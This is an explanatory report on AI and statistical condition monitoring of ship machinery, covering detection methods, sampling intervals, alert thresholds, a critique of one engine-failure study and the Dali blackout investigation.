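# AI Condition Monitoring and Automated Inspection on Ships: Reliability, Human Oversight and Accountability

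## Condition monitoring on ships and the people who rely on it

Condition monitoring means collecting and processing data that show the state of a machine or structure over time. Ships' engineers have long done it with thermometers, pressure gauges and a hand on the casing. Software now does part of this work by reading the sensors, assessing whether a fault may be developing and sending someone an alert. Some of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. An alert means that something may be going wrong, but it does not necessarily require immediate action. An alarm comes from the alarm system that every ship must carry, and it requires a prompt response.

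Most modern ships carry more than 300 pieces of machinery, each with its own maintenance needs, according to Bureau Veritas' *Finding the right machinery maintenance system for ship owners*. Bureau Veritas is a classification society ("class" for short), which sets technical rules for ships and surveys them against those rules. The International Safety Management Code, which covers how shipping companies run their ships, requires every owner to have a maintenance system, but owners can choose from many kinds.

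### Four ways to look after a pump

On a ship, a pump pushes seawater through the main engine's coolers. An electric motor turns the pump's shaft, which runs in bearings that slowly wear. The crew can run the pump until a bearing seizes and then repair it. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime*, call this reactive maintenance and associate it with unpredictable, often costly downtime. It can be reasonable if the ship has a second pump on standby and a spare bearing in the store, since the repair may then take only an afternoon. Without them, the engine can overheat, and the ship has to slow down or stop.

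The crew can instead open the pump on a schedule, say every two years or every 8,000 running hours, and replace the bearings whatever their condition. This prevents many breakdowns, but it throws away good bearings, and each time people take a healthy machine apart, they may reassemble it badly. The schedule also doesn't help with a bearing that starts to fail at 5,000 hours.

Under condition-based maintenance, the crew does the work when monitoring shows a need for it. For example, someone measures a pump's vibration each month, or a fixed sensor measures it continuously, and the crew leaves the bearing in place until the readings worsen. Predictive maintenance adds software that estimates how long the bearing has left, so that the office can order the part and schedule the job for a convenient port call. Bureau Veritas treats this as a refined form of condition-based maintenance. Kalogeropoulos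 and colleagues cite an estimate that predictive maintenance cuts maintenance costs by 20 to 50 per cent, but that range is too wide to be much use in budgeting for one ship.

In practice one ship can use all four. Nobody needs a forecast for a galley fan.

### From a reading to a repair

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Condition Based Maintenance* (2024) divide a monitoring system's work into four functions, and a reading from the pump passes through them in order.

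Condition monitoring starts with collecting data. A sensor on the bearing housing measures vibration. It may be permanently installed and record automatically, or a qualified person may bring a portable instrument to the machine. The crew may also take a sample, usually of lubricating oil, and send it to a laboratory. Sampling intervals vary widely. In a worked example for a diesel generator, Bureau Veritas has the fixed vibration sensor sampling every 30 minutes and allows two months between oil analyses.

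The second function is data processing. An engineer can learn little from a raw vibration trace, so software reduces it to an hourly average or maximum, or to a spectrum that shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency, and passes the result on. Problems introduced at this stage carry through to later ones. In *AI at Sea*, Reiner (2026) lists drifting sensors, missing values and inconsistent naming among the problems that can cause a model that worked well in the laboratory to fail.

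Then come diagnosis and prognosis, which the guideline groups as one function. Diagnosis works from symptoms to the nature of the fault, and prognosis estimates the machine's future state or the time left before it fails. Both need a baseline, the recorded behaviour of the machine when healthy. In the generator example the baseline vibration is 3, the system gives a warning when a reading strays from it by 1, and the top level begins at 2. If the pump had the same settings, a reading of 4.2 would bring a warning. Bureau Veritas attaches an action to each level: at the middle one the crew measures more often or makes further checks and small adjustments, and at the top one it schedules a repair immediately. (Confusingly, the guideline's name for the top level is "alarm", although the signal comes from the monitoring system and not from the ship's required alarm system.)

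Health management, the last function, turns the finding into advice, in this case to renew the bearing at the motor end before the next long passage. The advice goes into the computerised maintenance management system, the database that holds the ship's job list and repair history.

Software does not have to perform every step. In oil analysis, for example, the crew takes the sample and the laboratory does nearly everything else. A buyer who hears that a product "does condition monitoring" should therefore ask which of the four functions it performs and who performs the rest.

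### Fixed limits and learned ones

The vibration warning above uses a fixed threshold. The software only has to compare the measured vibration with a limit set by the equipment maker or an international standard. Bureau Veritas uses the word "predictive" only for systems that produce both a diagnosis and a prognosis, using complex algorithms, machine learning and data on faults across many similar machines. Such systems need a large amount of good data.

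A pump that vibrates more at full speed than at half speed needs a fixed alarm limit above its highest healthy vibration, so the limit can miss a small fault at low speed. A learned model instead estimates the vibration of a healthy pump at the current speed, flow and water temperature, and subtracts that estimate from the measurement to get the residual. If the model expects 2.4 at half speed and the sensor reads 3.6, the residual is 1.2. That may be worth investigating, but a fixed limit of 4 would not have flagged it.

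How a model is trained depends on what records exist. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues distinguish supervised learning, which needs labelled examples of healthy and faulty behaviour, from semi-supervised learning, which can work from healthy behaviour alone. Semi-supervised learning suits a pump that has run for six years without a breakdown, but the resulting model can detect unusual behaviour without being able to distinguish a worn bearing from a half-closed valve. The field's unsolved problems, according to the same review, include scarce maritime data and models that transfer poorly between settings.

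The line between the two kinds is blurred. Reiner points out that marine products usually mix physical models, written rules and machine learning. Bureau Veritas accepts that a rule-based system can provide a kind of prognosis if it takes readings often enough to follow the fault as it develops.

Structural inspection differs from machinery monitoring because a hull plate or tank wall has no shaft speed or running temperature to track. It corrodes or cracks over years, and people mostly find the damage by inspecting it in person or by sending a drone or robot. An inspection produces a set of images or a map of steel thickness from a single day, whereas monitoring a pump produces a continuous stream of data. Reiner describes wall-climbing robots from Gecko Robotics that measure steel with ultrasound. In one US Navy application, they collected more than 4.2 million data points, compared with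 around 100 by traditional methods. These figures measure coverage and do not show how many more defects the robots found.

### Who does what

The chief engineer is the officer in charge of the ship's machinery and, under class rules, of its monitoring scheme. The rest of the engine-room crew make the rounds, take portable readings, draw oil samples and open a pump after an alert. They also know things that no sensor records, such as which cable somebody knocked loose last week. Their routine includes checking the safeguards. One checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* has an entry for checking the alarm history and whether anyone has inhibited (switched off) an alarm.

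The owner buys the ship and decides whether to pay for monitoring. Many owners hand the daily running to a ship manager, a company that supplies the crew and plans the maintenance. Either may run a shore monitoring centre, where staff watch ship data remotely, or buy the service from a specialist firm or the machine's manufacturer. In *Your way to net zero and increased efficiency*, the engine maker Everllence describes its own service, in which algorithms analyse real-time data from hundreds of sensors, and experts watch the results and advise by video and audio chat.

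Equipment makers are well placed to monitor their own machines because they designed them and can compare one ship's engine with thousands of others. "We know the engine better than anybody else in the world," an Everllence executive says in MarineLink's *OEMs Partner on Digital Machinery Management* (2026). But a maker that also sells spare parts and service visits earns money when its own system recommends them. Some suppliers focus less on a single machine. Accelleron, which sells engine and turbocharger software, uses signals from whatever sensors are already on board. A ship with machinery from a dozen makers can have several monitoring systems, each covering only some of the equipment in the engine room.

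The classification society and the flag state oversee the ship but do not operate or repair its machinery. The classification society approves the monitoring arrangements and sends surveyors, and the ship's certificates depend on their inspections. It may also examine the systems and services ashore. Bureau Veritas says in *PrimeServ Assist* that, for two new ships built for Wah Kwong Maritime Transport, it audited Everllence's cloud platform, its advisory service and its remote centres for two-stroke engines. The flag state is the country in which the owner has registered the ship. Its law applies on board, and it is responsible for enforcing the international conventions, though it often delegates the surveys to classification societies.

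Finally, the hull and machinery insurer pays for much of the damage when the pump's failure destroys expensive equipment. Its interest in early warning has grown as repairs have become more expensive. In its *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial puts hull claims costs per vessel 33 per cent above their level before Covid-19, and attributes this partly to scarce skilled labour, long waits for parts and crowded shipyards.

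### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Many merchant ships leave the engine room empty for part of the day, typically at night. Regulators call such an engine room a periodically unattended machinery space. The engineers work in the daytime and take turns on call, and the alarm system replaces the person who would otherwise be on watch.

In 1971 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships*. Under it, a fire-detection alarm should reach both the bridge and a responsible engineer officer. According to a U.S. Coast Guard circular, amendments to SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, introduced binding requirements for unattended spaces and took effect on 1 September 1984.

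National rules specify how the alarms must be connected. The Government of Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces*, as it stood in June 2024, requires the alarm system to connect to the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, to their cabins. At least one cabin must stay connected at all times. Some alarms must also sound on the bridge.

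If a pump's bearing overheats at three in the morning, an alarm wakes the engineer on call, who starts the standby pump. A monitoring system might have sent an alert about the same bearing three weeks earlier, and that alert could have waited until morning. Regulators already worry about the number of signals on ships, as Riviera reported in *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, so deciding whether any alert should ring in a cabin requires care.

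### True alerts, false alerts and silence

At any moment the pump either has a developing fault or does not, and the system either sends an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The pump has a developing fault | The pump is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends an alert | True alert: the crew finds a worn bearing and renews it | False alert: the crew opens the pump and finds nothing wrong |
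| The system sends no alert | Missed fault: the bearing seizes without a usable warning | Correct silence: the pump runs on and nobody disturbs it |

An alert that arrives ten minutes before a bearing seizes is a missed fault for most purposes, because nobody can do much with it. A false alert wastes labour and reduces the crew's trust in the system, while a missed fault can destroy the pump or the engine that depends on it. *AI emerges as maintenance tool* (2026), an article from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA), reports that studies by the classification society Lloyd's Register found AI maintenance systems reporting wear where there was none and overlooking real problems.

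Real cases are hard to sort into the table. If the crew replaces a bearing after an alert and finds slight wear on the old one, the alert may have been early or wrong, and nobody can now find out whether the bearing would have failed. The absence of an alert is even harder to judge, because nobody opens a pump that seems to be working well. Bureau Veritas wants the crew's findings after every fault or failure to be compared with the monitoring system's output, and any disagreement to be investigated.

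### What ships use in 2026

Simple monitoring is common, and predictive monitoring is spreading from a small base. Bureau Veritas says most owners still choose one of two traditional survey arrangements. In one, the class surveyor inspects all machinery every five years. In the other, the chief engineer does the inspections over the same period and a surveyor confirms them. Neither arrangement depends on condition monitoring. The American classification society ABS (2026) wrote in June that AI, robotics and advanced sensing were "beginning to shape real-world operations".

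Contracts give some idea of how widely AI condition monitoring is used. In October 2025, the Finnish engine maker Wärtsilä agreed to provide AI-enabled predictive maintenance on 14 liquefied natural gas carriers, and in January 2026 it agreed to cover 12 more, RINA reported. AI also monitors essential systems on a crane vessel and a drillship operated by Saipem, according to the same article. Accelleron supplies its engine-performance software to around 100 ships belonging to one partner's customers and expects that number to reach about 500, according to MarineLink. These examples involve expensive ships or large suppliers' fleets, and the contracts don't show how well the systems work.

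Most of the available figures on results come from the sellers. According to Reiner, Wärtsilä reports that its diagnostics cut unscheduled maintenance by an average of 25 per cent and that its staff resolved 90 per cent of issues remotely. Engineers validate each diagnosis in that service, so these results reflect the combined work of software and people. Owners who buy such a service may also maintain their ships better than most, which would make the service look more effective than it is when their ships are compared with the rest of the fleet.

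*Why 81% of Maritime Companies Are Piloting AI* (Yagnamurthy, 2025) summarises a survey that the software vendor Marcura commissioned or co-produced. In the survey, 81 per cent of maritime companies were running AI pilots of some kind, but only 23 per cent were training staff to use AI and 11 per cent had the policies needed to expand. Even some suppliers are cautious about AI. One automation firm told the Cyprus Mail that it expects AI to grow mainly in tools that support human decisions (*Maritime sector balances AI adoption with caution and safety focus*, 2026).

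Machinery damage or failure, the problem these products address, caused 1,505 of the 2,818 shipping incidents reported worldwide in 2025, or 53 per cent, by Allianz Commercial's count. Collisions came next with 260. *The Engine Room Problem And Why Machinery Failure Remains Shipping's Dominant Risk* (Morgan, 2026) puts the share over the ten years to 2025 at 45 per cent, or 12,991 of 28,660 incidents. The count covers every vessel over 100 gross tons, including tugs and fishing boats. It does not separate bearings that wore out over months from parts that broke without warning, so it cannot be used to work out how many of the 1,505 incidents a monitoring system could have caught.

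## Choosing which failures to monitor and how to detect them

An owner deciding what to monitor has to start with the ways each machine can fail, which engineers call its failure modes, because only some failures leave traces beforehand. A monitoring system can pick up a bearing wearing out over months, but not a part that will break without warning. The failure that stops the ship may not show in the dozens of pressures and temperatures the ship already records, because shipyards mostly fit those sensors so that the crew can run the engine safely. An owner who starts with that data, perhaps because a supplier has offered to look for patterns in it, may therefore miss that failure.

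### Listing the failure modes

ABS's *Guide for Surveys Based on Machinery Reliability and Maintenance Techniques* (2023) describes one way to choose which failures to monitor. A team first ranks the equipment by how much a failure would affect safety, the environment, operations and cost. For the top quarter, ABS recommends a full analysis that gives the causes of each failure mode, its effect on the system, a way to detect it and a remedy. For the bottom quarter, it recommends running the equipment until it breaks, although machinery subject to class survey must still undergo the ordinary periodic survey.

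For each failure mode, a monitoring project also needs to list a measurable symptom and the P-F interval, which is the time between when a developing fault first becomes detectable and functional failure, when the machine stops doing its job. Part of the list for the seawater pump might look like this, with typical intervals for vibration and infrared taken from ABS's *Guidance Notes on Equipment Condition Monitoring Techniques* (2016).

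| Failure mode | Effect | Measurable symptom | P-F interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wears | Pump seizes and the engine loses cooling | Vibration at the bearing housing | Weeks to months |
| Impeller erodes | Flow falls slowly | Lower discharge pressure at the same speed | Unknown until the owner has records |
| Motor terminal works loose | Motor stops | Hot spot in an infrared image | Minutes to months |
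| Standby pump will not start | No backup when the running pump fails | None while the pump stands idle | None; only a test start finds the fault |

The P-F interval depends on the monitoring technique as well as the fault. A worn bearing may vibrate for weeks before its housing gets noticeably warmer, so an owner who measures only temperature gets less warning.

Bureau Veritas asks owners for a similar table. Its example pairs an unbalanced turbocharger rotor with a vibration sensor, and bearing damage with oil analysis. If one technique is not reliable enough given how serious the failure would be, the owner can add a second. The example marks the failure mode column as optional, but if the owner leaves it blank, the table will not show which failures the sensors cover.

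The list also shows where replacing parts on a schedule makes little sense. ABS's *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004) reproduces six failure patterns from a 1978 study by Nowlan and Heap. Pump impellers wear out, so their failure rate climbs steeply after a certain age. Roller and ball bearings fail at a roughly constant rate at any age, and electronic components fail most often when they are new. If the rate is constant, a new bearing is as likely to fail next month as the one it replaced. Monitoring is most useful for failures like these, which age does not predict but which still give some warning.

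### How often to measure

The usual practice, according to ABS, is to measure at about half the P-F interval, so that at least one measurement falls within the warning period. That measurement may still come too late to be useful. In the worst case the fault becomes detectable just after someone has taken a reading, and nobody can find it until the next one. Then somebody has to analyse the result, and only the time after that is available for ordering parts and doing the repair. So the timing has to satisfy this rule:

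P-F interval − sampling interval − analysis time ≥ time needed to act

Suppose a bearing fault can be detected 8 weeks before failure, analysis takes 1 week and a replacement takes 5 weeks to arrive. That leaves 8 − 1 − 5 = 2 weeks, so the crew must measure at least every 2 weeks. If they measured every 4 weeks, half the 8-week P-F interval, in the worst case only 3 weeks would remain for a delivery that takes 5. ABS tells owners to shorten the interval in such cases, but its calculation leaves out the analysis time, which matters on a ship that has to send an oil sample ashore at the next port and wait for a laboratory.

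The rule becomes stricter if the analyst wants a second reading to confirm the first. Two sampling intervals then have to fit into the same 2 weeks, so the crew must measure weekly. A permanently fixed sensor reduces the sampling interval almost to nothing, but it doesn't shorten the delivery time. If a replacement bearing takes 8 weeks to arrive, more frequent measurement won't help, and the owner has to keep a spare on board.

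The P-F interval is usually the least certain number in the calculation. ABS advises choosing a sampling interval well below the shortest likely P-F interval and revising it with experience. In its example, a crew measures pump vibration weekly and finds several developing faults, but the pumps keep running while scheduling delays hold up repairs for six to eight weeks. ABS concludes that the P-F interval is probably at least six weeks and that the crew can measure every three weeks. However, a few pumps lasting that long is weak evidence that others will, and a three-week sampling interval would be too long if parts took five weeks to arrive.

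For failures that develop within minutes or hours, ABS excludes manual readings and suggests an automatic device that can shut the machine down.

### Models of healthy behaviour

Once the list shows that a failure has a symptom and leaves enough time, the owner can choose a way to detect it. A common choice is to learn a healthy machine's behaviour with a regression model, which predicts one reading from others, such as vibration from speed and power. The healthy readings should cover the machine's whole range of loads. Engineers often express the residual as a share of the prediction, with *y* for the measurement and *ŷ* for the prediction:

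e = (y − ŷ) / ŷ

The pump that vibrated at 3.6 when the model expected 2.4 has a residual of 0.5, or 50 per cent.

A model that predicts normal sensor readings depends on the healthy data used to train it. If the ship spent the training period in northern waters, warm seawater in the Red Sea may produce residuals, or gaps between measured and predicted values, without any fault. If the pump already had a slightly bent shaft, the model will treat the bent shaft as normal. When engine power is an input, a fault that changes the power also shifts the prediction, so the residual can shrink when it should grow. A large residual identifies the abnormal signal but not the cause, since high vibration could come from a worn bearing, a loose foundation bolt or a bad sensor.

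An autoencoder works on all the signals together. It is a neural network that compresses, for example, twenty readings into four numbers and then tries to rebuild the original twenty from them. Because its training data come from a healthy machine, it rebuilds healthy combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The usual measure is the average squared difference between the *n* readings and their reconstructions, called the reconstruction error:

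E = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An autoencoder can reveal faults that a limit on any single reading would miss. A bearing temperature that rises while load and seawater temperature both fall may be well within its normal range, but the combination is unusual, so the reconstruction error rises. The method needs complete sets of readings taken at the same moment. Its weakness is that it gives one total error for the whole engine. Maione, Lino and colleagues (2026), in *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures*, prefer regression because a separate residual for each signal makes it easier to find the faulty part. An engineer can look at the autoencoder's error signal by signal, but the network rebuilds every reading from the same few numbers, so one bad sensor can distort the reconstruction of several good ones.

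### When a small residual persists

A single large residual may be noise, while a small one that persists for days may be a fault. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, deals with this by accumulating evidence. The engineer describes two possibilities. In one the machine is healthy and the residuals scatter around zero. In the other it has a fault and they scatter around some higher value *m*. After each reading the software adds to a running total *S*, which for ordinary bell-shaped scatter with standard deviation σ grows by

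(m / σ²) × (r − m/2)

where *r* is the latest residual. The total rises when the reading fits the faulty description better and falls when it fits the healthy one.

The system sends an alert at the upper limit, ln((1 − β)/α). At the lower limit, ln(β/(1 − α)), it classes the machine as healthy and starts again from zero. Between the limits, it waits for another reading. Here α is the chance of a false alarm that the owner will accept, and β is the accepted chance of passing a faulty machine as healthy.

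If *m* = 1, σ = 0.5 and both chances are 1 per cent, the limits are +4.6 and −4.6, and each reading adds 4 × (r − 0.5). A steady residual of 1.0 adds 2 each time and crosses the upper limit at the third reading. A steady residual of 0.7 adds 0.8 each time and crosses it at the sixth. Neither residual would cross a plain limit set at three standard deviations, which is 1.5.

The test needs an accurate estimate of the normal scatter, and it assumes that successive readings err independently. At sea they often don't, because a change of load or weather can push the residuals up together for hours, and the total climbs although nothing is wrong. The 1 per cent applies to each verdict, not to each year. A healthy pump read every half hour could produce some 16 verdicts a day, which would allow about one false alert a week, so choosing α is part of choosing the alert threshold. The test shows only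 that the average has moved. Like the model that supplies its residuals, it cannot identify a fault.

### Naming the fault in a bearing

Vibration analysis can do better, because the geometry of a rolling bearing ties particular faults to particular frequencies. If the outer ring has a pit in it, each ball knocks as it rolls over the damage. For a simple bearing with *n* balls of diameter *d*, set in a circle of diameter *D* and turning with a shaft at *f* revolutions per second, the knocks come at

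outer ring: (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D)

inner ring: (n/2) × f × (1 + d/D)

If a pump shaft turns 25 times a second in a bearing with nine balls and a ratio of ball diameter to pitch diameter (*d/D*) of 0.2, a damaged outer ring produces 90 knocks a second and a damaged inner ring produces 135. A peak at 25 Hz in the vibration spectrum more likely means that the shaft or impeller is out of balance. An analyst can tell these faults apart from the full spectrum, but not from an hourly average of the total vibration.

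The analyst needs the bearing's dimensions, the exact shaft speed and a baseline from comparable conditions. ABS warns that a machine may vibrate less in port than at sea, and that a generator may vibrate less at 30 per cent load than at 80 per cent. It therefore recommends a standard test condition for machines whose speed or load varies. Comparing readings taken under different conditions can lead the analyst to report a fault that doesn't exist or miss one that does. ABS also reserves vibration waveform analysis for trained and experienced technicians, whom few ships carry.

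The formulas only work for bearings with balls or rollers. The crankshaft of a large marine diesel normally turns in plain bearings, where a film of oil separates two smooth surfaces. Engineers monitor these bearings by measuring their temperature, analysing the oil and detecting the oil mist that an overheated bearing gives off.

Software can also learn to name faults from labelled examples, although real failures are scarce. In *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic*, Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 11,934 simulated states of a frigate's propulsion plant. It distinguished a decayed gas-turbine compressor from a sound one with 99.24 per cent accuracy, and a decayed turbine from a sound one with 98.91 per cent. A support vector machine, a standard method, did slightly better on both but did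 not offer the explanations the work aimed to provide. The data contained only those two kinds of decay, so the classifier could not identify a cracked gear tooth, for example. It could only label the compressor and turbine as "decayed" or "not decayed".

### Estimating the time left

The simplest way to estimate a machine's remaining life is to extend a trend until it meets a limit. If a pump's vibration is 3, rises by 0.1 a week and must not exceed 5, the pump has (5 − 3)/0.1 = 20 weeks left. But nobody knows the slope exactly. If the readings fit a rise of 0.07 or 0.15 a week equally well, the pump could have anywhere from 13 to 29 weeks left.

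That range matters more than the central estimate. If a spare takes 14 weeks to arrive, an owner told only "20 weeks" may wait, but should order today because a range of 13 to 29 weeks means the failure could come before the spare does. Some forecasting methods produce such a range directly. The review of failure prediction by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues distinguishes models that give a single value from probabilistic ones, which give a distribution of possible future values and therefore a prediction interval. A buyer should ask for the interval, and for evidence that past failures fell inside it as often as the supplier promised.

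These estimates of remaining life require either records of similar machines that ran until they failed or a defensible limit. They also assume that condition will keep declining at the same rate, but ABS's diagram of a developing failure shows it declining faster as failure approaches. Each estimate covers only the fault that produces the trend, so a pump whose bearing has an estimated 20 weeks left could still have a motor failure tomorrow.

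### One engine and one collapsed bearing

Trend methods suit slow wear, but Maione and colleagues set out to detect what they call catastrophic failures, which destroy a component suddenly. They had rare data from a real one. A sixteen-cylinder marine diesel from the Italian maker Isotta Fraschini Motori, fitted with more than ninety sensors, was running through a planned load profile from minimum power to maximum and back. When it reached maximum power, a bearing collapsed. The existing alarm sounded and the operator shut the engine down, but too late to save it.

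The researchers compared the faulty run with healthy values and kept the signals that deviated most. These were the water circuit's pump pressure, fuel pressure, injector outlet pressure, common-rail pressure, turbocharger speed and oil mist readings from three sensors. They smoothed the data with a 300-second moving average, then doubled the healthy records from 37,109 to 74,218 with a variational autoencoder, a version of the autoencoder that can generate new data resembling the old.

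The researchers used these to train three kinds of model to predict each signal from engine speed and power. A decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, did best on the training data but badly on the test data. Its mean squared error for turbocharger speed was 430 on the training data and 574,069 on the test data. The researchers chose a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 trees, because it had the lowest test error on every signal, including 343,723 for turbocharger speed.

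Their main idea was to watch how fast the residual changes as well as how large it is. From the residual *e* they computed a first derivative, its speed of change, and a second, its acceleration:

v(t) = (e(t+1) − e(t)) / ΔT

a(t) = (v(t+1) − v(t)) / ΔT

where ΔT is the time between readings. Since no established limits exist for these quantities, they ran the model on a healthy load profile and took the highest values of *v* and *a* as the thresholds. Anything above them in the faulty run counted as a detection.

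For fuel pressure, the derivatives briefly crossed their thresholds before the residual reached the 5 per cent limit used to represent an ordinary alarm. For the water-circuit pressure, they were above the thresholds from the start. Maione and colleagues compared this method with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around healthy data and marks each new reading as inside or outside. Its output switched between inside and outside until about five and a half hours into the faulty run, then stayed outside, too late to save the engine. They conclude that the derivatives detect the failure earlier and would give operators time to stop.

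The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because it comes from one failure on one engine, and the researchers picked the signals after seeing which ones changed during that failure. A different bearing collapse might affect other signals. The researchers plan to try other engines next, which is the right step.

The thresholds are a bigger problem. A limit set at the highest value in a healthy run gives no false alerts in that run, but rougher seas or quicker changes of load may well push a healthy engine past it on another day. The paper reports no false-alert rate, so a chief engineer can't tell whether such a system would sound once a year or once a watch. The published procedure calls for shutting down the engine at each alert, and stopping a healthy engine in a narrow channel is dangerous, so whether the method is usable at all depends on that rate.

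The water pressure signal makes this worse because it was over its limit from time zero. Maione and colleagues treat this as very early detection, but the bearing did not collapse until the engine reached full power. The damage may have been there from the start, or the cooling system may have been set up differently that day, and the published results do not show which. The researchers discounted early readings that the support vector machine flagged as abnormal because a crew might take them for false alarms, but a crew could also take a constant water pressure alert for a false alarm.

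Smoothing may also explain some of the rate-of-change test's apparent lead over the ordinary limit. If a residual suddenly jumps by 10 per cent, its backward-looking 300-second average takes 150 seconds to reach 5 per cent, but the average's rate of change jumps at once. The researchers appear to have applied both tests to the smoothed data. If they did, the averaging delayed the ordinary limit's alarm by minutes, when they say even a few seconds matter. A fair comparison would include the raw signal.

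The generated data don't fill the gap either. They lowered the forest's test errors, but the researchers seem to have mixed them into the test set too, and they can't contain operating conditions the engine never ran under. The alert also wouldn't have identified the bearing as the problem. The paper shows curves for two signals, water and fuel pressure, and an engineer following them would have gone to the wrong part of the engine.

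A residual that starts to climb steeply is still a reasonable cause for concern. To show that the method works, someone would have to count how often the residual crosses the threshold during months of healthy running on several engines, and then measure how much warning it gives before failures that were not used to choose the signals.

### The loose wire on the *Dali*

Every method described so far assumes that some sensor responds to the fault. On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six highway workers. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the first blackout to one loose signal wire in the main switchboard. A label sleeve covered part of the wire's metal-tipped end and stopped it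 from going fully into its terminal. The tip could still conduct while resting against the closed clamp, until it lost contact.

When the wire came loose, a device that needed voltage from it opened a breaker, and the low-voltage network went dead. The pumps for steering and for the engine's cooling water stopped, and the main engine then shut down. The ship's system for monitoring propulsion and power generation gave no warning. Losing the wire had the same electrical effect as an operator turning the breaker switch to "open", so no measured value left its permitted range. Investigators later reproduced the blackout by pulling the wire out, again without a warning or alarm beforehand.

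More data ashore would not have helped the *Dali*. Its operator, Synergy, could follow the ship's machinery in real time from its offices, and its technical staff were in touch with the crew at least daily. They still did not know that for at least seven months the crew had been using a pump meant for flushing fuel pipes to supply fuel to two generators. The second blackout happened because that pump did not restart after the first.

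Ordinary inspection had not found the wire either. The last six-monthly switchboard check was on 23 March, three days before the accident, but its instructions did not require checking every signal wire. The ship, including its switchboard, had thousands of terminals for such wires. Testing them all by hand would mean switching off equipment, and repeated handling can loosen or damage a connection.

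The NTSB recommended infrared thermal imaging instead. A poor contact carries current through a smaller area, so it gets warmer than a good one, and a camera can detect the difference without anyone touching the wire. The investigators found only that imaging "may have" identified the fault. They asked Synergy to add imaging to its routine maintenance, with class approval, and asked the ship's classification society, ClassNK, to urge other societies to spread the lesson.

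Thermal imaging can find a loose contact only when current is heating it, and the transformer that this breaker fed had been out of use for at least seven months until the day before the accident. A survey during that time could easily have missed the wire. The thermal images of loose connections in ABS's guidance come from a heater and a motor drive, which carry much more current than a signal wire. ABS also notes that the cameras work poorly through metal or glass covers. An owner who adopts thermal imaging therefore has to survey standby equipment while it is running, with the panels open and a trained person using the camera.

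The NTSB also made recommendations that did not depend on detection. It asked the terminal's manufacturer to warn customers about badly placed labels, and the shipbuilder to change how its electricians fit the labels. It also recommended that Synergy keep the transformer breakers in automatic mode except during maintenance. On the *Dali* they were in manual mode, and the crew took 58 seconds to restore low-voltage power. In automatic mode, the second transformer would have taken over after about 10 seconds, although the main engine would still have stopped and the crew would have had to restart it.

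## Setting the alert threshold

Every detection method produces a number, such as a residual or a reconstruction error, and someone has to decide how large it must be before the system sends an alert. A low threshold produces false alerts, but a high one may delay the warning or miss the fault altogether. Choosing a threshold is difficult on a ship because real faults are rare.

### Accurate detectors and false alerts

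Suppose a system monitors 40 items, such as pumps, fans and generator bearings, and scores each one every hour, making 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 decisions a year. The supplier quotes a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent, so a healthy item sets off an alert in one hour out of a thousand. Four items develop real faults during the year, and the system detects 90 per cent of such faults.

false alerts: 350,400 × 0.001 ≈ 350

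true alerts: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

precision: 3.6 / (3.6 + 350) ≈ 1 per cent

About 99.9 per cent of the system's decisions are correct, yet 99 of every 100 alerts are for healthy machines. Catching all four faults would raise the share of alerts that are true only from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Precision also depends on what the supplier counts as an alert. If each fault lasts 500 hours and the system flags 90 per cent of those hours, the supplier can count every flagged hour and report 1,800 true alerts against 348 false ones, a precision of 84 per cent. The crew would still get about 350 false alerts a year. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alerts per ship per month and the share of faults caught, rather than precision per reading.

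Adding sensors produces more false alerts at a given threshold. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works through an extreme case with 100,000 channels, each tested every second. Holding false alerts to one every ten days would require a threshold about 6.8 standard deviations from normal, which could hide slowly developing faults.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but delays the detection of real faults. If the noise follows a bell curve, cutting the false-alert rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 means raising the threshold from 3.3 to 4.4 standard deviations. A steadily growing fault that would reach the lower threshold after six weeks would reach the higher one after eight, and the owner may have needed those two weeks to get a spare part on board.

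### Where the bend in the curve misleads

Real noise often doesn't follow a bell curve. In *From PREVENTion to REACTion*, Rossi, Mariani and Riganelli (2025) tested a failure predictor called PREVENT on simulations of a compressed air system from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. PREVENT uses an autoencoder trained on healthy operation and flags a reading when its reconstruction error exceeds the average error in training by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

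The researchers ran eight fault scenarios and counted as a false positive anything PREVENT flagged before the simulated fault began. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False positives in all eight scenarios | Scenarios with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,485 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,645 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 283 | 0 |
| 6 | 71 | 4 |
| 7.5 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 10.5 | 9 | 7 |

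If readings followed a bell curve, about one in a billion would exceed six standard deviations. The 71 false positives at that setting show that engineers cannot calculate the false-alert rate from the number of standard deviations alone. One scenario accounts for 10 of the 13 false positives at a setting of 9, and all nine false positives at the highest setting. An engineer who saw this pattern on a real ship should find out what was unusual about that period of operation before raising the limit for everything else.

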